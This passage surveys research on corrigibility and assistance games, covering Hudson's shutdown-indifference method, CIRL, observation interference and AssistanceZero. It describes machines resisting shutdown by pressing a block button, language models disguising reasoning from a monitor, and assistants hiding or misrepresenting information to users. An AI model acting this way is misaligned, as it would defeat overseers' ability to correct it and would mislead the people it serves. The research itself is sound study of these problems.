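Hudson's own method changes a machine's goal so that it has no reason to resist correction. In one example, a machine is trying to reach a target and has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. It can also make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. If the designers simply forbid it to refuse requests, it will press the button. Hudson instead lets the machine refuse requests at no cost, and then calculates a new reward for each action. The new reward is the value the action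 would have under the original goal if the machine refused every request, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The numbers here are only for illustration:

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9 + δ |

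Under both goals, the machine does best to go straight to the target, but the original goal favors refusing requests and the new one favors accepting them. The designers also set the discount factor to zero and give the reward as soon as the machine chooses an action, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect rewards later. Hudson reports that the method worked in simple grid worlds. When Hudson applied it to language models through a prompt, the models disguised their reasoning from a monitor much less often.

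The method requires the machine to predict accurately how well each action would turn out if it refused all requests. Every other way of blocking a request must carry at least a small penalty, or the machine may be indifferent between blocking requests and allowing them. The original goal also must not include the machine's survival as an end in itself.

Hudson's method works for almost any goal, whereas the off-switch game requires the machine to be trying to satisfy the person's preferences. This makthe method useful when designers have specified the wrong goal, but it also means that the machine will pursue a harmful goal until someone intervenes. A machine with Hudson's transformed goal would stop if told to, but unlike an uncertain machine, it might have no reason to ask before it shreds the papers, so the person would have to notice the mistake in time.

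## The assistance game between one person and one machine

In the off-switch game, each side makes one decision, and the person can inform the machine only by allowing its plan or stopping it. Help usually involves a longer exchange. The person can teach, and the machine can ask questions, wait for more evidence, or try making coffee under guidance, none of which passive IRL includes.

### The parts of the game

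Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this exchange as a game for two players with the same payoff. An assistance game has the following parts, shown here with the kitchen as an example:

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | The kettle is cold or hot |
| A_P and A_M | The actions open to the person and to the machine | Heat water, make coffee, make tea, ask, wait |
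| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Heating works nine times in ten |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Coffee or tea |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, which depends on θ | 3 for the favourite drink, 2 for the other |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | The kettle is cold, and each θ has probability one half |
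| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and earn the same reward. The machine's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, while the person's can also depend on θ.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. The best pair has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. A player's best response is the policy that gives the highest expected reward when the other player's policy is fixed. In the best pair, each policy is a best response to the other.

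In an assistance game, the person teaches and the machine learns when doing so raises their shared reward, but the definition requires neither. In earlier research on teaching algorithms, by contrast, the designer made fast learning the goal. The game also differs from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must design incentives for an employee who has their own goals. The machine in an assistance game has no competing goals, so it can fail the person only because it lacks information or plans badly.

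The idea of helping someone whose goal is hidden is older than the assistance game. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied a person who picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and a machine that sees the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the machine may choose to do nothing. In tests with people playing two simple computer games, machines built on this model substantially reduced the players' effort.

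In that model the person follows a fixed policy, which the machine treats as part of its environment, so the person cannot decide to teach the machine. Hadfield-Menell's team made the person a second decision-maker, who can take into account how the machine will respond.

### What the machine has to remember

The hidden-goal model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state. After each step, the agent gets an observation whose probability depends on the state, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which state it is in. It can then plan as if the belief were a state, by working out which beliefs each action might lead to and how much reward it could earn from there.

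In the hidden-goal model, the full state consists of the state of the world, which the machine sees, and the person's goal, which is fixed and hidden from the machine. The person's actions serve as observations of the goal. Because the machine plans over its beliefs about the goal, it has a reason to ask questions even without a bonus for curiosity. A question is an action that takes time but may lead to a belief from which the machine can expect to do better.

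The machine doesn't need to remember how it reached its belief. Suppose one machine has seen the person make one cup of coffee, and another has seen the person make coffee, then tea, then coffee again. With β = 1, both assign a probability of 0.73 to θ = coffee. If their kettles are also in the same state, the machines face the same possible futures with the same probabilities, so the same plan is best for both.

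When the person also chooses a policy, this reasoning seems to become circular. What an action reveals depends on why the person chose it, and a person who wants to teach chooses actions based on how the machine will interpret them. In general, games in which several players share a payoff but hold private information are extremely hard to solve, because each player has to track what the others might have seen and might believe. The time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

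Assistance games are easier to solve because θ is the only private information. The person has seen everything the machine has seen, so they can work out the machine's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP whose single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator that sees the world but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "if you prefer coffee, heat the water; if you prefer tea, wait". The person applies the rule to their own θ. The coordinator then sees what the person does and updates its belief about θ.

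The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies in the original game, and the players can carry out any plan the coordinator makes, so the POMDP has the same best total reward as the game. It has one state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ, so 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ give 1,000 states. The equivalence also means that some best pair of policies uses very little memory. The machine acts on the present state and its belief, while the person acts on the present state, θ and the machine's belief.

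*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the machine's belief update depends on the person's whole policy, not just the action it observes. Making coffee is strong evidence for θ = coffee if tea lovers would have made tea, but no evidence if they would have made coffee too.

The reduction makes the problem smaller, but it is still hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even in the hidden-goal model, so computer scientists expect the time needed to grow exponentially in the worst cases. In those cases, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. The coordinator also has to choose from a huge number of possible rules. If each player has four actions, the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 options when there are two values of θ, and more than four million when there are ten. *An Efficient,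 Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid listing them all.

The reduction also relies on the person knowing θ from the start. Someone trying a new café's menu does not yet know which drink they like best, so the machine also has to track what they have learned. Simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) showed that a machine could help such a person, but could leave them worse off than no help if it ignored their learning.

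### Paperclips and staples

An example by Hadfield-Menell's team shows why a person might deliberately choose a slightly worse action. A person and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine sees what the person made and can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

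Suppose the person acts as an expert would if no machine were present. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A machine that sees two staples then knows only that θ is below 0.5. It will get no more evidence, so it can act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

Now suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are worth very slightly more. The person's options are:

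| Person makes | Value | Machine then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The expert would make two staples. By making one of each instead, the person loses 0.02 on their own work but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

To find every θ for which this is worthwhile, count what the two of them make together. The person is in effect choosing between 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), 51 of each, worth 51, and 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. One of each is at least as good as two staples when

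51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92

and at least as good as two paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92.

The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). If the machine knew θ, it would make 50 of each over a slightly wider range, from 4/9 to 5/9. Near the edges of that range, making one of each would improve the machine's choice too little to make up for what the person would lose on their own two items.

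If the machine takes this into account, it interprets two staples as a sign that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22 instead of 0.25. Its best response is still to make 90 staples if it sees two staples, and 50 of each if it sees one of each. The person's policy and the machine's policy are therefore best responses to each other. IRL is the machine's best response to an expert, but acting as an expert is not the person's best response to a machine that uses IRL.

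Expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a machine, even when it expects them. Hadfield-Menell's team conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, because users will learn which demonstrations teach the machine well. A program that assumes users always behave as experts may draw wrong conclusions from people who are trying to help it.

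Averaged over all values of θ in this example, the expert policy earns 69 and the teaching policy about 69.3. The gain is small because teaching changes the person's choice for only about 11% of values. A person who taught too much, by making one of each whenever θ was in the middle third, would earn only 68.1, less than an expert.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that two policies can be best responses to each other and still earn less than another pair. Suppose the players reverse the natural code, so that the person makes two paperclips to mean "I want staples" and the machine interprets them that way. With θ = 0.1, they earn 0.2 + 81 = 81.2, compared with 82.8 under the natural code. But neither can do better by changing alone. If only the person switches to the natural code, the machine makes 90 paperclips and the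 total falls to 10.8. The imaginary coordinator avoids this by instructing both players, but a real designer can program only the machine.

### Demonstrations that teach

The 2016 paper also tested teaching on a larger problem. A simulated person steered a machine around a grid for the first half of each run. In the second half, the machine started from a random square and moved by itself. A square's reward depended on its distance from each of 3 or 10 fixed points, and each point had a weight between −1 and 1. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random and had the machine learn with maximum-entropy IRL.

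In the paper's illustration, an expert demonstrator goes straight to the area with the highest reward and stays there, so the machine learns where that area is but little else. A demonstrator who wants to teach also visits a second good area, which makes the machine's estimate of the rewards much more accurate.

Finding the person's exact best response would again mean solving a POMDP, so the researchers used a shortcut based on feature matching. Their program first calculates φ_θ, the average feature totals that the machine would expect from a person with the true θ. It then looks for the single path that maximises

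θ · φ(path) − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes feature totals that differ from φ_θ, because they might mislead the machine. The number η determines how much reward the person gives up to teach.

Hadfield-Menell reports the average results. Regret here is the reward the machine loses by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one.

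| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Distance between inferred and true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed almost all the regret with three features and nearly three quarters with ten, although with ten the inferred rewards were hardly closer to the true ones. This is possible because a machine can behave well with the wrong reward weights, as Abbeel and Ng showed in their work on feature matching.

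Teaching worked best when the machine expected the person to be moderately noisy. With β near 0, the machine learns nothing. If β is very large, it expects only the best path, and many reward functions share the same best path, so the person cannot show it which one is right.

No real person took part. The simulated teacher could calculate what the machine would expect, and the researchers had tuned η in advance. Someone who had to guess how the machine learns would probably teach less effectively.

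### Learning and acting in one policy

In both examples, the machine learns first and acts afterwards, as is usual in RLHF. Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Russell, argued against separating learning from acting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They wanted a single policy to decide at every step whether to ask, wait or act.

One of their examples is a machine that has to bake a pie while the person is at work and can't be asked which filling they want. Suppose the person will be back in an hour, the crust takes an hour to make and the filling takes 20 minutes. A machine that must finish learning before it acts either guesses the filling or waits for the person and serves the pie 80 minutes after they get home. A machine with a single policy for learning and acting can plan around an answer it does not have yet. It makes the crust first, because every pie needs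 one, then asks about the filling when the person gets home and serves the pie 20 minutes later.

A single policy can also save the person from irrelevant questions. The machine might need to know whether wormy apples go in the compost or the bin. If one batch in ten has worms, a machine that asks all its questions in advance will ask this one unnecessarily nine times out of ten. A machine that can ask later will ask only if it finds worms. It can also learn from what the person does while they work together, such as which fruit they start to wash.

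Combining the stages cannot do worse in principle, because the assistance game also allows a policy that asks every question first and then acts on the answers. The best policy in the game must be at least as good as that one. But this holds only if the machine's model of the person is right and the machine can find the best policy, which is harder when it has to plan its questions and actions together. If the model is wrong, the machine may also misjudge which questions it can skip.

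*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes a machine that advises a person and leaves the decisions to them. It learns about their preferences and biases while it helps, so it can focus on the uncertainty that affects its advice. *AssistanceZero* (2025) criticises coding assistants that complete what the user is typing, arguing that an assistant should complement the user's actions, not merely predict or replace them. It also argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception. In RLHF, a machine can gain by tricking a person into giving a bad answer a good rating. In an assistance game, the machine's reward is the person's actual reward, which a good rating does not in itself increase.

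### Reasons to hide information

A machine that shares the person's reward can still have reason to keep information from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither side sees the whole state of the world. Both sides may have private observations in these games, so the reduction to a small POMDP no longer applies. The paper defines a machine as interfering with observations if it takes an action that leaves the person less informed than another action would, when both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

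In their first example, a machine tries to install CUDA, a program for running calculations on graphics cards, on a computer that does not record errors by default. The installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without an error record, the person can't tell whether the installation worked. The experiment is then worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the machine switches error recording on first, the person runs the experiment only when it will work, and the outcome is worth 0.5 on average. The best machine therefore reveals its failures, whereas earlier work had found that RLHF can reward a machine for hiding them. Emmons and colleagues prove that a machine with no private information never needs to interfere.

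In a second example, the machine does have private information. The person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. The machine knows which versions work with the other software on the computer, but can communicate only by removing versions from the list. Suppose two of the six available versions work. With the full list, the person has a one-in-three chance of choosing a working version. If the machine removes the four that do not work, the person is certain to choose one that does, even if they take the list at face value.

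This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never has a negative value, because the shorter list is less informative only to someone who does not know how the machine shortened it. A person who knows the machine's policy can infer that every version left on the list works, which they could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the machine's policy as a whole does not interfere in this broader sense. In Garber's file deletion game, the machine also conveys information by choosing when to ask.

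If the machine can tell the person which versions work, it doesn't need to remove any. The theorem behind this assumes that messages take no time or effort and that the person understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail sometimes, even for a machine that can send text messages.

A machine may also interfere with what a person sees to find out what they want. In another example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so the choice would reveal only the person's preferred brand. The machine can make one of them look like a graphics computer and see which the person picks. Suppose the right brand is worth 1 and the right type 10, and the machine will later choose a type for another job.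 If the machine doesn't interfere, the person gets the right brand now and the machine guesses the type later, for an average total of 6. If it interferes, the person gets a random brand now but the right type later, for an average total of 10.5.

In ordinary language, the machine has lied. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with less certainty. A person who believes what is on the screen would still be misled. The machine's incentive to mislead disappears if the person can state their preferences freely. It would also disappear if the person used their choice of brand as a code for the type they wanted, but the researchers consider that implausible. If the person minded being misled and the reward function included this, the machine would have to weigh that against the benefit of misleading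 them.

The last incentive comes from people's mistakes. For example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The machine can show a full manual page, which gives both values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, a noisily rational person with β = 1 expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98.2% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, they choose the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average value of 3.86.

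Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long page, which is plausible, but the formula does not include length. In the formula, people are more careless when the stakes are low, and the summary does better only because it hides from them that the stakes are sometimes low. Whether real people would benefit depends on whether they are also more careless at low stakes.

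The researchers also simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees one quality of every product. The machine sees the other quality of some products and can hide products from the person. When the machine saw none of these other qualities, hiding any product lowered the average payoff. The best number of products to hide rose as the machine saw more of them.

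The person's reliability mattered too. Suppose the machine knows the quality it can observe for two of the five products, and hides every product except the one it expects to be best. The average payoff is then about 1.21, however the person chooses. With nothing hidden, someone who chooses at random gets 1.0, so the policy helps them. Someone who always picks the product with the highest quality they can see gets 1.33, so the policy harms them. A machine that underestimates a person's judgement could therefore hide products when the person would have chosen better without its help.

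Every machine in these examples acts for the person's benefit, but a person who discovers that a machine has hidden something can't tell from that alone whether it had a good reason. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they hide information and let users override that choice.

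## Computing good strategies for assistance games

Most of the assistance games described so far are small enough to solve by hand. In a larger game, a program has to find the policies, which is difficult for two reasons. The machine has to plan over its own future beliefs, and the number of possible futures grows quickly. If each of the two players has 20 actions, five steps can unfold in 400⁵ ways, or about ten trillion. The machine also needs an accurate model of how people respond to it, because a plan that is optimal under the wrong model may not help anyone.

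### A faster update

Even in a small game, the imaginary coordinator from the previous section may have millions of options, each combining a rule for the person with an action for the machine. Malik and colleagues showed that a program does not have to try them all, because the person knows θ and can be expected to choose well without instructions.

Their method works backwards from the end of the game. At each step it considers a plan for the machine, which consists of an action now and a follow-up plan for each thing the person might do. Given such a plan, the program can calculate how good each of the person's actions would be for each θ, and it keeps only the best:

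V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over a_P of Σ T(s′ | s, a_P, a_M) × V′(s′, θ; a_P)

Here a_P is the person's action, a_M is the machine's, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V′ is the value of the follow-up plan that the machine has ready for a_P. The calculation no longer includes the rules for the person, so the program has to compare only the machine's actions. Malik's team proved that the resulting policy is still the best one. The method can also handle a noisily rational person, which the original reduction could not. In that case, the program replaces the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by how likely each one is.

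The researchers tested the update on a game in which a person and a machine prepare a meal together and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients made the game harder for both methods to solve because they add actions for the machine. For larger games, the researchers combined the update with approximate search and solved one with about ten billion states.

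The solutions included teaching that nobody had programmed. Suppose a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes, and the machine starts by preparing the meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because bread is in both recipes and would not show which meal they want. The machine then infers that they want a sandwich, since someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. A person and machine using these strategies always prepared the right meal. When the person acted as if alone and the machine used ordinary IRL, they failed up to half the time.

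### When a machine should expect to be taught

The person in this example is pedagogic, meaning that they choose actions partly to inform the machine. The machine is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets those actions as chosen partly to inform it. A literal machine assumes that the person acts as they would alone. Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) shows how much the difference between a pragmatic and a literal machine can matter.

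In one example, a person and a machine have stacked one block on another. Each will add one more block, and the person goes first. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a reward of 1, and each wrong block earns −1.

Someone who wants the wide shape and acts as if alone always puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they choose the side half the time. If b is the literal machine's prior probability for the wide shape, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

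P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

After one move, the machine's belief that the person wants the wide shape cannot exceed this ceiling, however rational it assumes the person to be. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is one third, so the machine still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the machine becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it. The ceiling is above one half only if b is above one third. If b is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it, whatever they do.

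A pragmatic machine first works out how a person would teach a literal machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose b is 0.2 and the literal machine chooses its own block with β = 1. After a side block, it puts its block on top 66% of the time, and after a top block, it puts its block at the side 88% of the time. A person who wants the tall shape has an expected payoff of 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. A person who wants the wide shape has an expected payoff of 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. Each goal now has its own best action. If the person reliably takes it, a pragmatic machine that observes a side block can conclude with certainty that they want the wide shape, even if it initially assigned that goal a very low probability.

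The imagined mistakes are essential. If the literal machine never made any, both starts would be worth 2 to someone who wants the tall shape, so a side block would stay ambiguous.

Lazarski and Fisac turn this reasoning into an algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response:

1. For each goal, find the best actions for a person acting alone.
2. For each of those the person might take, and every other action open to them, calculate the literal machine's belief and its noisy response.
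3. For each goal, find the person's best actions given those responses.
4. Check that no action is best for two goals, and that each one still lets the pair earn as much as if the machine had known the goal all along.
5. If both checks pass, return the list of actions that signal each goal.

The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. When the checks pass, the result is an optimal pair of policies for the whole game, because the machine's uncertainty disappears after one step. But few games pass. The person needs at least as many actions as there are goals, so four actions could not distinguish ten drinks. The person must also be able to signal their goal without losing anything, which rules out the paperclip game, where a person gives up a little of their own output to teach the machine. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future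 work any games in which one action fits several goals.

A pragmatic machine also depends on the person actually teaching. In the block game with b = 0.2, the average rewards for perfectly rational players are:

| | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic machine | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal machine | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The worst case is a pragmatic machine with a person who is not teaching. Half the people who want the tall shape start at the side without meaning anything by it, and the machine takes this as a signal for the wide one. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in any game where the players share a payoff, this mismatch is never better than the opposite one, a literal machine with a person who is teaching. The literal machine is a best response to a person who acts as if alone, so with that person it does at least as well as a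 pragmatic machine. If the person starts to teach the literal machine, the reward stays the same or rises.

They also used data from 60 people who moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either harmless or took away 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and also earned the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic machine did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal machine did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pragmatic machine was no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach.

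Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90% but still beat the literal machine's, so real people must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

A more accurate model of behaviour may not solve this. In an example with nine observations, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but gives the correct goals a lower combined probability (0.125 versus 0.148). The first model is better at predicting how often people take actions that already reveal their goal, which doesn't help the machine infer it, but worse on the one ambiguous action.

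Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic machine gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, whether or not its model is accurate. The two sides measure different things. In the block game, the literal machine earns more on average from people who don't teach, but someone who wants the wide shape can get it only with a pragmatic machine. People who want the tall shape could learn to start on top when using that machine, but neither study let people learn this way by working with the machine. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on making machines easier to teach.

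### AssistanceZero

Assistance games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, describes one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A machine helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. θ is the complete plan of the house, which only the person can see. Each block that a player correctly places or removes earns 1, and each mistake earns −1. A player can dig a foundation with little knowledge of the plan but needs to know much more of it to add the final decorations.

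One approach is to fix a model of the person and look for the machine's best response to it. This avoids circular reasoning about who is teaching whom, but the machine can learn to expect teaching only if the modeled person teaches.

Laidlaw's team first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward, but the resulting machine built almost nothing. The reward was a noisy signal because it also depended on the person's actions, and because even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the machine learned to leave blocks alone. The best variant got extra training in placing the right blocks and was rewarded only for its own. The team warn that a machine rewarded this way might stop the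 person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by looking ahead. AlphaZero knows the rules and the reward, but a machine in an assistance game knows neither the plan of the house nor what the person will do next. The new program therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, all calculated from the history of the game so far:

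- a policy, which gives a probability to each machine action
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a prediction of θ, in the form of a probability for each type of block in each cell
- a prediction of the person's next action

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures in a tree search:

1. At the present history h, pick the machine action a with the highest score, Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of a in earlier simulations, π is the policy output, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried a at h, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c sets how much to explore.
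2. Draw an action for the person from the network's prediction and work out the next state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plans. If an empty cell has a 70% chance of needing a brick, placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Continue until the search reaches a history it has not seen before, take the network's value estimate there, and update the averages along the path.

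In training, the policy output learns to match the choices of the search, and the value output learns to match the rewards that followed. The other two learn from the true plan and the person's actual moves, which the program can look up because the games are simulated. In 1,000 test games with new houses and a simulated person, the results were:

| Machine | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by machine |
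|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best variant of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage does not come from extra computation during the game.

The simulated person in these tests imitated real players. To find out which model of a person is best for training, the researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models. Four of them show the pattern:

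| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.2 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.9 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 2.0 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The first model approximates noisily rational choice, the usual assumption in IRL, and it predicted people's actions worst. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up and it worked too slowly. The researchers chose the combined model, which searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what people tend to do.

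The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a machine trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating machine 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the other blocks like them.

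The study did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF. Imitation is only the first stage of RLHF, and here the machine had just nine sessions of expert help to imitate, after earlier training on simulated games. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would have required people to compare single moves, but that more than half of these are steps from one place to another, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The results therefore show that a machine can learn to help in a very large assistance game, but not that AssistanceZero works better than RLHF.

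### What efficient learning can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved what an efficient algorithm can achieve in a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round the person sees a new θ and acts, the machine sees the action and responds, and both see the reward.

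Suppose the person can press a red or a blue button, and the machine can respond to each with coffee, tea or cocoa. The person wants coffee on 50% of mornings, tea on 30% and cocoa on 20%, and the right drink is worth 1. The pair does best by using one button for coffee and the other for tea, which earns 0.8 on average. This example has only 72 pairs of policies to compare, but one with ten buttons, ten drinks and 20 possible preferences has 10³⁰.

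The researchers made the problem manageable by treating the machine's policy as a list of pairs, such as "red, coffee", from which the person picks the best one each morning. Adding pairs to the list has diminishing returns. For example, "blue, coffee" would be worth 0.5 on an empty list but adds nothing if "red, coffee" is already there. For problems with this structure, efficient algorithms can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The long-run guarantee in the example is therefore about 0.51 a morning, although the person and machine may do better.

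Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP. Few computer scientists believe RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The person and the machine can reach this 63% share while learning separately. The person's algorithm calculates a good pair of policies, follows the person's half and rarely changes it. The machine learns the other half by trial and error, and has to adapt quickly when the person's policy changes. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game, that is an average of 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes, the shortfall grows only as √T, an average of 0.01 per round over the same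 number of rounds.

The machine's part is easy because its algorithm needs only its own actions and the rewards. Expecting a person to follow the other algorithm is less realistic. The machine also observes the reward after every round, which it never does in the usual assistance game. The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to the machine's actions, as when a machine leads someone to believe conspiracy theories.

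### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train language models this way. Messages would be the actions, and θ a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the conversation had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the person, so that the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the person had not noticed. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would also have a reason to ask questions that lead to a better result. RLHF gives a model little reason to ask questions, since people usually compare single answers.

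Developers have built parts of this. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and estimating how well that would serve the user's goal. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and 25,000 synthetic conversations to train models to ask for clarification, and reports a success rate 80% higher than the original model's. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), every assistant trained over several turns with simulated users did better than the untrained version. Rewards from the simulated users worked better than rewards from a separate judge and needed much less computation.

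A model also has to stop asking questions at the right time and use the user's reply correctly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark for when to stop asking. If a user asks where the City-County Building is, the model should ask which city they mean, then answer without asking anything else. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies using the reply as the bottleneck, since models can ask a good question and still answer wrongly after the user replies.

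Most of these results depend on simulated users, and the Minecraft study showed how much a model of a person can differ from real people. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), developers usually prompt a language model to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained as assistants do this poorly, and introduced a model trained on messages from real users instead. Assistants performed worse with this more realistic simulated user, so tests with role-playing models may make assistants look better than they are.

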